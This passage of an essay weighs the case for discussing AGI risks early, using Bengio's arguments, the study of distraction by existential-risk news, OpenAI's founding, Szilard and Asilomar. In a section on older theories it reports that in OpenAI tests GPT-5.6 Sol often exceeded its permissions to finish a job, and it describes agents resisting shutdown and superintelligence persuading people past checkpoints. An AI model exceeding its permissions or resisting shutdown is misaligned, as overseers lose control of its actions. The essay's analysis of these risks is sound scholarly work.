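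MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a bolder argument for waiting, which is that if superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable, no other preparation will matter, and if it is controllable, it can solve the remaining problems for us. They accept this reasoning for some tasks. Spending a fortune on searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon search much faster. But a dictator could use a less advanced system to seize power before the helpful superintelligence arrives. Even excellent advice from a superintelligence would not bring elections forward or give an official ten years' background knowledge in a week.

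| Better early | Better later |
|---|---|
| Finding out which dangers are credible | Repairing faults specific to one system |
| Training people and building a field | Searches that AI will soon do much faster |
| Agreements that depend on nobody knowing who will win | Detailed rules for technology that nobody has designed |
| Treaties and institutions that take years to set up | Choices that will still be open when better advice exists |

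Long projects keep more of their value than people tend to assume. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late would reduce the book's expected value by only a fifth. This is the same inequality with s = 0 and L = 5.

### Bengio on acting without certainty

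In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), written a year after he changed his mind, Bengio answered about a dozen objections, including that it is too early to regulate something that does not yet exist. He replied that nobody could rule out that one more trick added to current methods would produce general AI, and that nobody knew when it would arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to put in place. Progress might continue at the same rate or stall for decades, he wrote, and the only rational response was to be humble and plan with that uncertainty.

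Bengio also argued that the burden of proof lay with the people who told him not to worry. Nobody knew how to make a general AI behave as its developers intended, and those people had no reliable method of controlling even the systems of 2024. Because the possible harm included extinction, he wanted very strong evidence before anyone concluded there was nothing to worry about.

Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however small the chance that he exists, because the reward in heaven would be infinite. If an infinite loss were worth preparing for no matter how unlikely it was, that would justify preparing for every imaginable catastrophe. Bengio replied that the chance is not tiny, citing the median estimate of 5 percent from the survey of AI authors. He added that the losses need not be infinite, since AI could do terrible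 but limited harm well before it threatened everyone.

That survey figure is too rough to rely on heavily, but his reply would still hold if the figure were lower. Even a 1 percent chance would be far higher than the probabilities at which Pascal's reasoning becomes absurd. Bengio agreed that nobody has a quantitative model of AI's future like those climate scientists use, and that opinion polls alone should not determine policy, but he denied that a risk should be treated as zero because nobody can put a number on it.

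His precautionary reasoning is hardest to apply when caution has serious downsides. He accepted that slowing AI down might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, and thought this was worth it if the alternative was a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. People who think the risk is lower, or who have cancer, may disagree. Uncertainty about T is a reason for all of them to support research into control, but it does not determine how long a delay they should accept.

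### Controlling capable systems

Bengio divides the danger into two problems. The control problem is how to make a very capable system do what people intend. The coordination problem is how to stop anyone from building an uncontrolled system or using a controlled one to dominate everyone else. If governments solved the coordination problem perfectly, they could all refrain from dangerous experiments and do without a solution to the control problem for as long as they liked.

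The time needed to prepare depends partly on whether people can work on different problems at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a reliable method of control needs six years of research and an international system of inspections needs eight years of negotiation. If the two run side by side, both are ready in eight years. If the diplomats cannot begin until the researchers finish and tell them what to inspect, preparation takes 14 years. Early discussion between the two groups could save years even if it made neither task shorter.

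Control is also the riskiest question to leave to a future superintelligence, because people would already have to trust the machine to rely on its advice about making machines trustworthy. They might get help from weaker systems that they can still check, but someone would have to build and test those systems first, which also takes time.

Russell wanted researchers to make an ambitious change early. He argued that they should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective and instead build machines that try to learn what people prefer. Hanson replied that this was a huge and expensive change to demand for the sake of systems whose design nobody knew. He added that future AI might consist of many limited services, none able to do much harm, and that engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working on its particular failures. The computer scientist Michael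 Littman, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compared such work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

Hanson had a good case against committing the whole field to one design, but a much weaker one against having some people explore several. Russell approvingly quoted Scott Alexander's observation that skeptics and believers both seemed to want a few bright people to start on the preliminary problems while everyone else avoided panic.

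The objection is also weaker now because researchers have concrete designs to study, as OpenAI did when it tested whether its models would exceed their permissions. Marek wanted a system to experiment on first, and those experiments can now begin. The remaining doubt is whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones, and waiting for those models will not settle it.

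### The moral status of AI

The question of whether an AI system could have interests that matter for their own sake follows a different timetable from control. Control becomes urgent when systems are capable enough to do serious harm, whereas moral status depends on whether a system can suffer or enjoy anything, which may have little to do with ability. Most people think it is wrong to torture a mouse, even though mice are far less capable than people. Bengio notes that consciousness is poorly understood and may not be necessary for general AI. T in this case is therefore the date of the first system with interests of its own, which could come before general AI, long after it, or never.

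Yudkowsky's worry about alarms is more serious for AI suffering than for loss of control. A system that escaped control would probably damage something sooner or later, and people would notice, but a system that suffered might leave no evidence that people could agree on. A chatbot trained on human writing can produce a moving description of pain whether or not it feels any.

Interests could quickly become entrenched on this question as well. A company that runs millions of copies of a model would lose money if the law restricted how it could use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect countries to compete, and those that protect digital beings might fall behind those that do not. They list the subject among the problems that may become harder to address before superintelligence can help, and they recommend starting early to design institutions to deal with it.

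People could be wrong in either direction about whether AI systems have interests. If they wrongly decided that the systems had none, they could cause suffering on an enormous scale, because programs are easy to copy. If they wrongly gave programs the rights of citizens, a company could create a million voters in an afternoon. A right not to be switched off would also remove one of the simplest ways of controlling a dangerous system. Lawyers who draft protections for AI and engineers who design off switches therefore have good reason to talk to each other before either group finishes its work.

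Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without agreeing, so a full answer may take longer than any plausible T. In that case no starting date is early enough, and the useful question is how to act while the doubt remains. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions is some help. Legal personhood for AI systems would be very hard to revoke, so a legislature might begin with narrower protections. A company that retires a model can keep the decision reversible by storing the parameters, since deletion is permanent.

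## Could early discussion be wasted or do harm?

The case for starting early depends on the assumptions that discussion takes few resources and does no damage, and critics dispute both. They say that talk of general AI distracts people from harms AI already causes, leads them to treat guesses as facts, and produces work that won't apply to the machines that are eventually built. They also say it encourages companies to build those machines sooner and results in bad rules and lost trust.

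Chalmers wanted about a hundred people to think hard about the subject. An objection counts against all early discussion only if it applies even to a group that small working quietly. Most of the objections don't apply to such a group, because they concern publicity, priorities or laws. Two still apply in part, since some early technical work may be useless no matter who does it, and ideas about powerful machines can reach people who want to build them.

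### Distraction from present harms

A 2023 editorial in Nature complained that doomsday talk was dominating debates about AI. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

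Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made a fuller case the same year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues). They pointed out that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that academics can study only so many dangers, and that people tend to focus on whatever others are focusing on. A subject as dramatic as extinction could therefore crowd out surveillance, disinformation and job losses.

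Richards and colleagues objected to making research on extinction a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but they did not want the research to stop. Like Russell, they used the example of an asteroid, but for the opposite purpose. They argued that a large strike is a known danger, yet humanity spends relatively little on preventing one. Astronomers do watch for asteroids, though, and a hundred people thinking about general AI would be a similarly modest effort.

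*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether alarming news about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited in May, and 4,800 Americans recruited in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed only in content. Participants then rated dangers in up to three ways: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if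 they happened.

If extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give present harms lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows how the ratings differed:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
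| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and a few would have looked significant by chance. In the third experiment, they also asked about capability on a ten-point scale, and neither difference on this scale was significant after adjustment.

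The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. The only result suggesting that they distracted people from present harms was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence that ordinary readers do not forget present harms when they hear about extinction, but weaker evidence that legislatures and funders don't neglect them. Participants read five headlines once and could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee that spends its week on one bill has to neglect another. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

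Another result is a reason for some caution about the ratings. Participants thought existential harm was less likely than present harms, but rated its impact, if it happened, about the same. Human extinction would plainly be worse than a wave of misinformation, so they can't have been using the scale to compare the size of the two. A shift of a few tenths of a point on such a scale is little evidence of what trade-offs people would make.

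In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at what politicians did while talk of extinction was at its peak. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or rose. Researchers' priorities don't seem to have changed much either, since only 3.4 percent of those in the 2024 UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

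These cases show that politicians can deal with both kinds of danger, but not how many more laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The seven philosophers and policy researchers who wrote the analysis are not all neutral, since one works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The group also concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

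Near-term and long-term research seem to compete partly because of their labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone found four meanings mixed together in "near-term" and "long-term", and worried that sorting researchers into two camps would lead both to neglect the questions in between. Today's systems can have very long-lasting effects. For example, hiring software could shut one group out of good jobs for a generation, leaving their children poorer. A researcher could study this as both a present harm and a long-run question without taking anything away from either camp.

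### How unlikely must a disaster be?

The editors of *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering" about extinction with serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price replied that they had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, cited the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggested that figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction.

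Under this rule, dismissing the danger requires much stronger evidence than investigating it does. The rule is less helpful for deciding how to divide a budget once people have investigated. A harm that is certain to affect millions of people may still deserve more money than an unlikely harm to everyone, particularly if nobody knows how to reduce the unlikely one. Richards and colleagues could therefore accept Price's rule, since they already support some research on extinction.

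Another reason they think most of the work can wait is that even a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its data centers until machines ran the whole economy. Before then, people would pass many checkpoints at which they could stop. Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after superintelligence arrives are unreliable, because such a system could earn money on financial markets and persuade people to do what it needed. Earlier checkpoints are more promising, but they work only if people have agreed on what to look for and who has the authority to halt a project, which requires early discussion.

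Another common argument is that AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, gullible or malicious, so ordinary safety work on those failings would also prevent the worst outcomes. This is partly true. A bank that checks its software properly is safer from both a bad chatbot and a very capable one. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may have to study the extreme cases to learn which human failings matter most in them.

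### Turning "if" into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that speculation itself could corrupt a debate. He was writing about the promises people made in the 2000s for nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described a pattern of argument that begins with a bare possibility and ends with a demand for action. A cautious person might say that if we could ever conquer aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounts to murder. A less cautious person drops the "if" and says that anyone who doubts the research today is already an accomplice to murder.

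Nordmann objected to the habit because it misleads people about what is likely and wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read minds, doctors were already using brain electrodes to change patients' movements and moods, and he thought this deserved the attention more.

Nordmann criticized Bostrom, among others. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption" that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that this treats the lack of a disproof as a reason for concern. He compared it to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. With global warming, he argued, people looked for remedies only after satisfying themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible.

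He was right that "nobody can rule it out" is a poor argument on its own, because the same is true of countless other things. But he also proposed a test for whether an extrapolation is reasonable, which is whether anyone is now paying for research based on the imagined future. General AI would have had trouble passing that test in 2007, but it passes easily in 2026, when several of the world's most valuable private companies say that building it is their purpose. Bostrom's modest claim about 2050 has also held up well.

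The mistake Nordmann described is still common. Suppose someone thinks general AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If she plans as though it will certainly arrive by then, she overstates the value of preparing by a factor of ten. The argument for early discussion avoids this mistake when it includes the probability, as the formula for the gain from starting early does, but Nordmann's criticism is fair when people leave the probability out.

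The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann the following year. She argued that if ethicists considered only current or likely problems, scientists would have no guidance when working on anything new, and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. If an outcome is bad enough, preparing for it can be worth the effort even when it is very unlikely. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should ask what would do the most good, whether the problem is present, likely or remote.

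Roache's standard is better than a ban on speculation, but it is hard to apply because it means comparing measurements of present harms with guesses about speculative ones, and an enthusiast can always guess a larger number. Nordmann's demand for evidence is a useful check on that. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a person can follow Roache in deciding which questions to consider and Nordmann in deciding how firmly to believe the answers.

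### Work on machines nobody has designed

Even when a discussion admits that its scenario is hypothetical, it may have too little information to work with. Brey (2012) wrote that ethical reflection on a technology's consequences "may be wholly speculative" during basic research, because nobody may know yet what devices will result. The essay *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* makes a similar point about nanotechnology, arguing that risk analysts' tools are useless when so little is known that no probability would mean anything. According to *Anticipatory ethics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, ethical analysis is most useful in advance, when even the engineers know little about how the finished technology will work.

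AI provides a test of how much this matters. In the 2000s and 2010s, writers including Stephen Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell developed a theory of how advanced AI agents would behave, mostly before anyone had built a capable language model. Swoboda and colleagues summarize its main steps, which can be compared with the systems that companies later built:

| Older idea | What it assumed | How it fits language models |
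|---|---|---|
| People cannot state exactly what they want, so a machine will carry out the wrong goal | Designers give the machine an explicit goal, which it takes literally | Poorly in its original form, since models usually grasp what a request leaves unsaid |
| Agents with almost any goal will seek resources and resist being switched off or changed | The machine plans many steps ahead | Poorly for a chatbot answering one question, better for agents that work for days |
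| A machine will improve itself until it far exceeds people | One system redesigns itself | Partly, since AI now speeds up research at the companies that build it |

The usual illustration of the first idea is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A current chatbot can explain what was wrong with his wish. So putting human wishes into words, which seemed a central difficulty at the time, has turned out to be easier than expected. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Midas's problem also remains in training, where the scores engineers use can be a bad substitute for what they want from the model.

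The second idea has lasted better because it depends on what a system does, not on how it works inside. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards often exceeded its permissions to finish a job, which is the kind of behavior the theory predicted. But GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. So not every capable agent exceeds its permissions in every test, and a theory that made this sound inevitable was too strong.

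Good's idea of an intelligence explosion still applies, but in a changed form. AI now speeds up its own development, as METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest, but this feedback comes from people working with many copies of a model, and they have to wait for experiments to finish. Someone who had prepared only for a single program rewriting itself overnight would have prepared for the wrong event.

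The general claims about agents that pursue goals have thus proved more accurate than the assumptions about how engineers would build them. A mathematician who spent the 2010s looking for a perfect goal to write into a machine may have wasted much of that time, whereas one who asked how to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions was working on a problem that companies now have. This fits Ord's advice to look for the right direction early and leave detailed solutions until later.

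Not knowing how general AI will be designed is a serious objection to some technical research, even if only a hundred people do it in private, but it hardly affects the other long-run questions. If a machine does a payroll clerk's job for less than she can live on, she needs another income whether or not the machine is a neural network. People can also discuss who should control general AI without knowing how it will work, and the founders of OpenAI were discussing this five years before ChatGPT.

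### Did worry help to start the race?

The most troubling objection is based on what those founders did with their worries. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI was announced that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email, which became public through a lawsuit Musk brought in 2024.

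Musk told the court in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's cofounder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports the response from OpenAI's lawyers, who said that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes", since he now runs his own AI company. The two sides disagree about who betrayed OpenAI's mission, but the evidence from 2015 is fairly clear about what that mission was. Musk and Altman agreed that year to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google and Facebook (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

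In November 2015 Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email published by OpenAI. But in a June 2015 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he had suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By September 2017 the founders also feared one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, could create one, but the proposed company structure would have allowed Musk to become a dictator too. They admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had made them careless about this risk. They compared themselves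 to AI experts who see no safety problem because "they don’t really believe that they’ll build AGI".

Musk left OpenAI in 2018. Its leaders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Altman still gave this reason for the change to a for-profit structure when he testified, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as devoted to safety. When Musk started xAI in 2023, Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would share human interests. Each new company had a reason to distrust the earlier ones and added to the competition.

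Testimony in a lawsuit is self-serving, but Altman wrote his first email nine years before the suit began. That email is strong evidence that worry about general AI helped to create OpenAI. It is harder to say whether general AI is closer as a result. According to Musk, Google already had the money, computers and talent, and it might have moved just as fast without OpenAI. But OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT probably made other companies hurry.

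Early discussion is meant to get answers ready sooner, but it can also make general AI arrive sooner. If it brings general AI forward by five years and the answers forward by only three, people end up two years worse off. Nobody knows these numbers for OpenAI, so its founding may have been a net gain or a net loss for safety.

The objection applies in part even to a hundred scholars working quietly, because they cannot control who reads their work or what readers conclude from it. But worry about the technology did not have to lead to building it. That step depended on Altman's premise that nobody could stop the technology, which he covered in two sentences of his email. Whether companies and governments could have agreed on limits was itself a long-run question, and it would have been easier to explore when only a few laboratories were involved. In this case the founders may have discussed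 too little before they acted.

Silence would also achieve less now than it might have in 2015, because the companies already exist and will not close if outsiders stop talking about the danger. The remaining concern, raised by Nature's editors, is that governments may hear "all-powerful machine" and decide they need to have it first. People who want to avoid that effect can emphasize the problem of control more, since a machine that nobody can control is of little use to the country that builds it first.

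### Warnings as advertising

Nature's editors also thought that doomsday talk attracts investors, and other critics have called it great marketing. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it attracts investors. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it made investors enthusiastic and other people worried at about the same time. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the risks.

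A lack of evidence is not very reassuring here, because investors seldom explain why they invested. Fear has helped to raise money at least once. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million, and by his own account the lab was started out of fear of what Google might do. Still, this objection is about warnings from people with something to sell. It makes sense to ask those people for their evidence, but the objection is no reason to ignore a warning from a professor who owns no shares.

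### Rules that come too early

Early discussion can lead to early laws, and laws written for imagined machines may fit real ones badly. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models for anyone to download. Such limits make sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to examine AI systems and leave the market to a few large companies. Researchers who have to fill out forms about extinction may also spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

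Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risk because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. He also objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as disruptive. Talk of extinction had produced a bill he considered too burdensome, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that such talk weakens the case for regulation.

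None of this counts against discussing rules before passing them. Legislators can compare drafts, attach expiry dates and make the strictest provisions depend on a later event, which fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions. They can also begin with measures that make sense under any forecast. For example, Richards and colleagues, who think a rogue AI is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, expect nearly everyone to agree that autonomous systems should have no part in the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

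### Crying wolf

People who warn of a disaster that doesn't come may be ignored the next time. Researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised helped bring on the AI winters, and warnings that prove wrong could do similar damage to safety work.

Warnings about extinction have a special disadvantage, because nobody would survive to see one come true. Suppose the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is exactly 10 percent, the low end of Hubinger's estimate. There is then a 90 percent chance that 2036 arrives without the disaster and many people conclude that he was wrong.

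So far there is more evidence that such warnings fail to move people than that they reduce trust. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organizations, concluded that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading five headlines raised people's ratings of how plausible extinction is by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The two findings are compatible, since people can find extinction slightly more plausible and still do nothing about it.

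Emergency rooms show that frequent false alarms need not destroy trust. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who said that doctors accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. A patient whose chest pain turns out to be indigestion usually still trusts the doctors, since they told him only that it might be his heart. People who warn about general AI can protect their credibility in the same way, by giving a probability instead of a date and saying what evidence would lower it. However, careful wording is sometimes lost in retelling, as happened with *AI 2027*.

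## What has early discussion achieved?

If the argument for starting early is right, people who discuss a technology before it arrives should be better prepared when it does. Supporters often cite two precedents: a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, and biologists who halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s. AI itself can now serve as a test, because researchers have been meeting to discuss its long-run dangers for more than a decade.

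### Szilard and the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of releasing the energy in atoms as "moonshine". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported this under the words "A theory exploded". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way it might be done. If a neutron, a particle found in atoms, could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and so on. In uranium, the element that eventually worked, about 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram.

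Rutherford was right that the methods physicists had in 1933 could not produce useful energy from atoms, and the first reactions Szilard proposed would not have worked either. The missing discovery, that neutrons can split uranium, came five years later. Szilard used the time before it to prepare, although Rutherford had dismissed the idea because no known method worked.

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British government to keep it secret. AI Impacts lists this among the past cases that most resemble early work on AI risk. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists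 responded coolly. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent, and considered secrecy foreign to science.

After the discovery that uranium splits became public in January 1939, Szilard, now in New York, again tried to persuade physicists to delay publishing their results. Fermi rejected the idea at first, but agreed to delay a paper when two colleagues outvoted him. Leading British physicists promised their support and several American laboratories joined. A team in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot refused. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A mistaken press report had also convinced them that Americans had already published the key result. Their paper of April 22 persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain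 and Germany soon alerted their governments.

The plan succeeded a year later. Gregory Breit, an American physicist who had talked at length with Szilard, wrote to journal editors in June 1940 asking them to send uranium papers to a committee before printing them. German troops were overrunning France, and the editors agreed. Within a few weeks, physicists in the United States had censored their whole field without a government order. Szilard had proposed such a system five years earlier, but physicists adopted it only after war had begun.

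The secrecy may have mattered a good deal. Szilard and his colleagues withheld Fermi's finding that carbon suited a reactor. German scientists, who measured carbon wrongly, used heavy water instead, a rare material they were short of throughout the war. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently never noticed. Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that he probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that it was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

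Szilard's best-known step was to warn President Roosevelt in 1939, in a letter signed by Albert Einstein. The letter led to a government committee that achieved little, and Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later rush to build the bomb. Einstein later regretted signing the letter. Ord credits the atomic scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but concludes that their efforts were "not obviously creating good effects overall."

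Atomic scientists settled one extreme worry before any atomic bomb had exploded. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and engulf the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the study, took the idea seriously, and calculations convinced the group that it could not happen. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider checked the calculations. Toby Ord finds that uncomfortable because in 1954 American scientists wrongly assumed that one ingredient of a new bomb would contribute nothing, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

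Szilard had advantages that people worried about AI lack. His field was small, a few journals controlled what everyone in it read, and by 1940 most of the physicists feared the same enemy. AI companies compete for customers in peacetime, and their product is useful for far more than weapons. The story still contains a warning for them, because Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the American and British projects within roughly two months to two years. Ord infers that a company cannot plan to build general AI first and make it safe afterward, because rivals would catch up before the safety work was finished. He therefore wants work on control to proceed alongside work on capability.

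### Asilomar, 1975

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist objected. A new technique then made such experiments much easier, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend some of them. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the same institute, everyone complied.

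The pause gave scientists time to meet at Asilomar in February 1975. They recommended four levels of precaution, depending on the risk, and put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, made the rules a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls fears of new plagues and permanent damage to the environment. Those dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. The scientists' caution may still have been reasonable, since even a 5 percent chance of a plague justifies a delay. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known the risks were so low. If the danger had been real, the precautions might not have been enough, because the weakened bacteria that scientists bred for safety were hardier than they thought. The clearest benefit was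 better safety habits in laboratories generally, which few had set out to achieve.

Asilomar, which people often cite as a success for early discussion, was not very early. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with experiments that were already possible. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can stop work quickly. They could do so because a delay set their research back by only some months and a few funders could enforce the rules. A company that stopped work on a leading AI model, by contrast, could lose its position in the market.

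The organizers also left out genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. Governments were dealing with the weapons separately, through a treaty that came into force a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. An agreement to slow AI would face the same difficulty if nobody could check who was complying.

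Critics have other complaints. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's admission that researchers feared public debate would "place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A critique reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that letting scientists govern themselves won public acceptance for a while but led to distrust later. *Scientific slop*, an article about AI-written research in genomics, argues that the rules were relaxed within a decade because of competitive pressure. Grace found that the scientists had always expected to relax them as evidence came in. Both explanations could be true. Because the experiments proved safe, nobody learned whether the rules would have held if the evidence had been worse.

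### The machines that never came

Self-replicating nanomachines are a less favorable precedent for early discussion. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings, which would take ten hours, there would be more than 68 billion of them. If such machines could feed on ordinary living matter, they might consume everything alive, a fate Drexler called "gray goo". In 2000, Bill Joy wrote an article in WIRED urging scientists to give up the research, and a 2003 US law ordered a study of nanotechnology that would cover self-replicating machines.

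The worry then faded. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering saw no sign that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that ordinary manufactured particles might be harmful to breathe. Drexler himself argued that year that a tiny factory would not need machines that roam and reproduce, so someone would have to build them on purpose, and nobody has done so in the forty years since his book.

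Many skeptics expected general AI to go the way of self-replicating nanomachines, which prompted an alarming argument about exponential growth but were never built. The early discussion of nanomachines seems to have done little damage, and it helped engineers see which designs to avoid. But it took attention from the particles people were already breathing, which was Nordmann's complaint about speculation. The two cases look very different by his test of whether anyone is paying for the research, because no large industry ever formed to build self-replicating nanomachines.

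The conclusion people draw from a single precedent therefore depends on which one they choose. The danger Szilard warned about was real, while those discussed at Asilomar and in Drexler's book came to little. People will overestimate the value of warnings if they consider only Szilard's case and underestimate it if they consider only Drexler's.

### What AI researchers produced, 2014–2017

Discussion of general AI became more organized after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and others together in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers. Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that summer. The sums were tiny by the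 AI industry's standards, but researchers could now get grants for work that had recently been embarrassing to propose.

In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set aside superintelligence and described five ways in which an ordinary learning system could cause accidents. Their example was a cleaning robot:

| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
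|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because going around would take longer |
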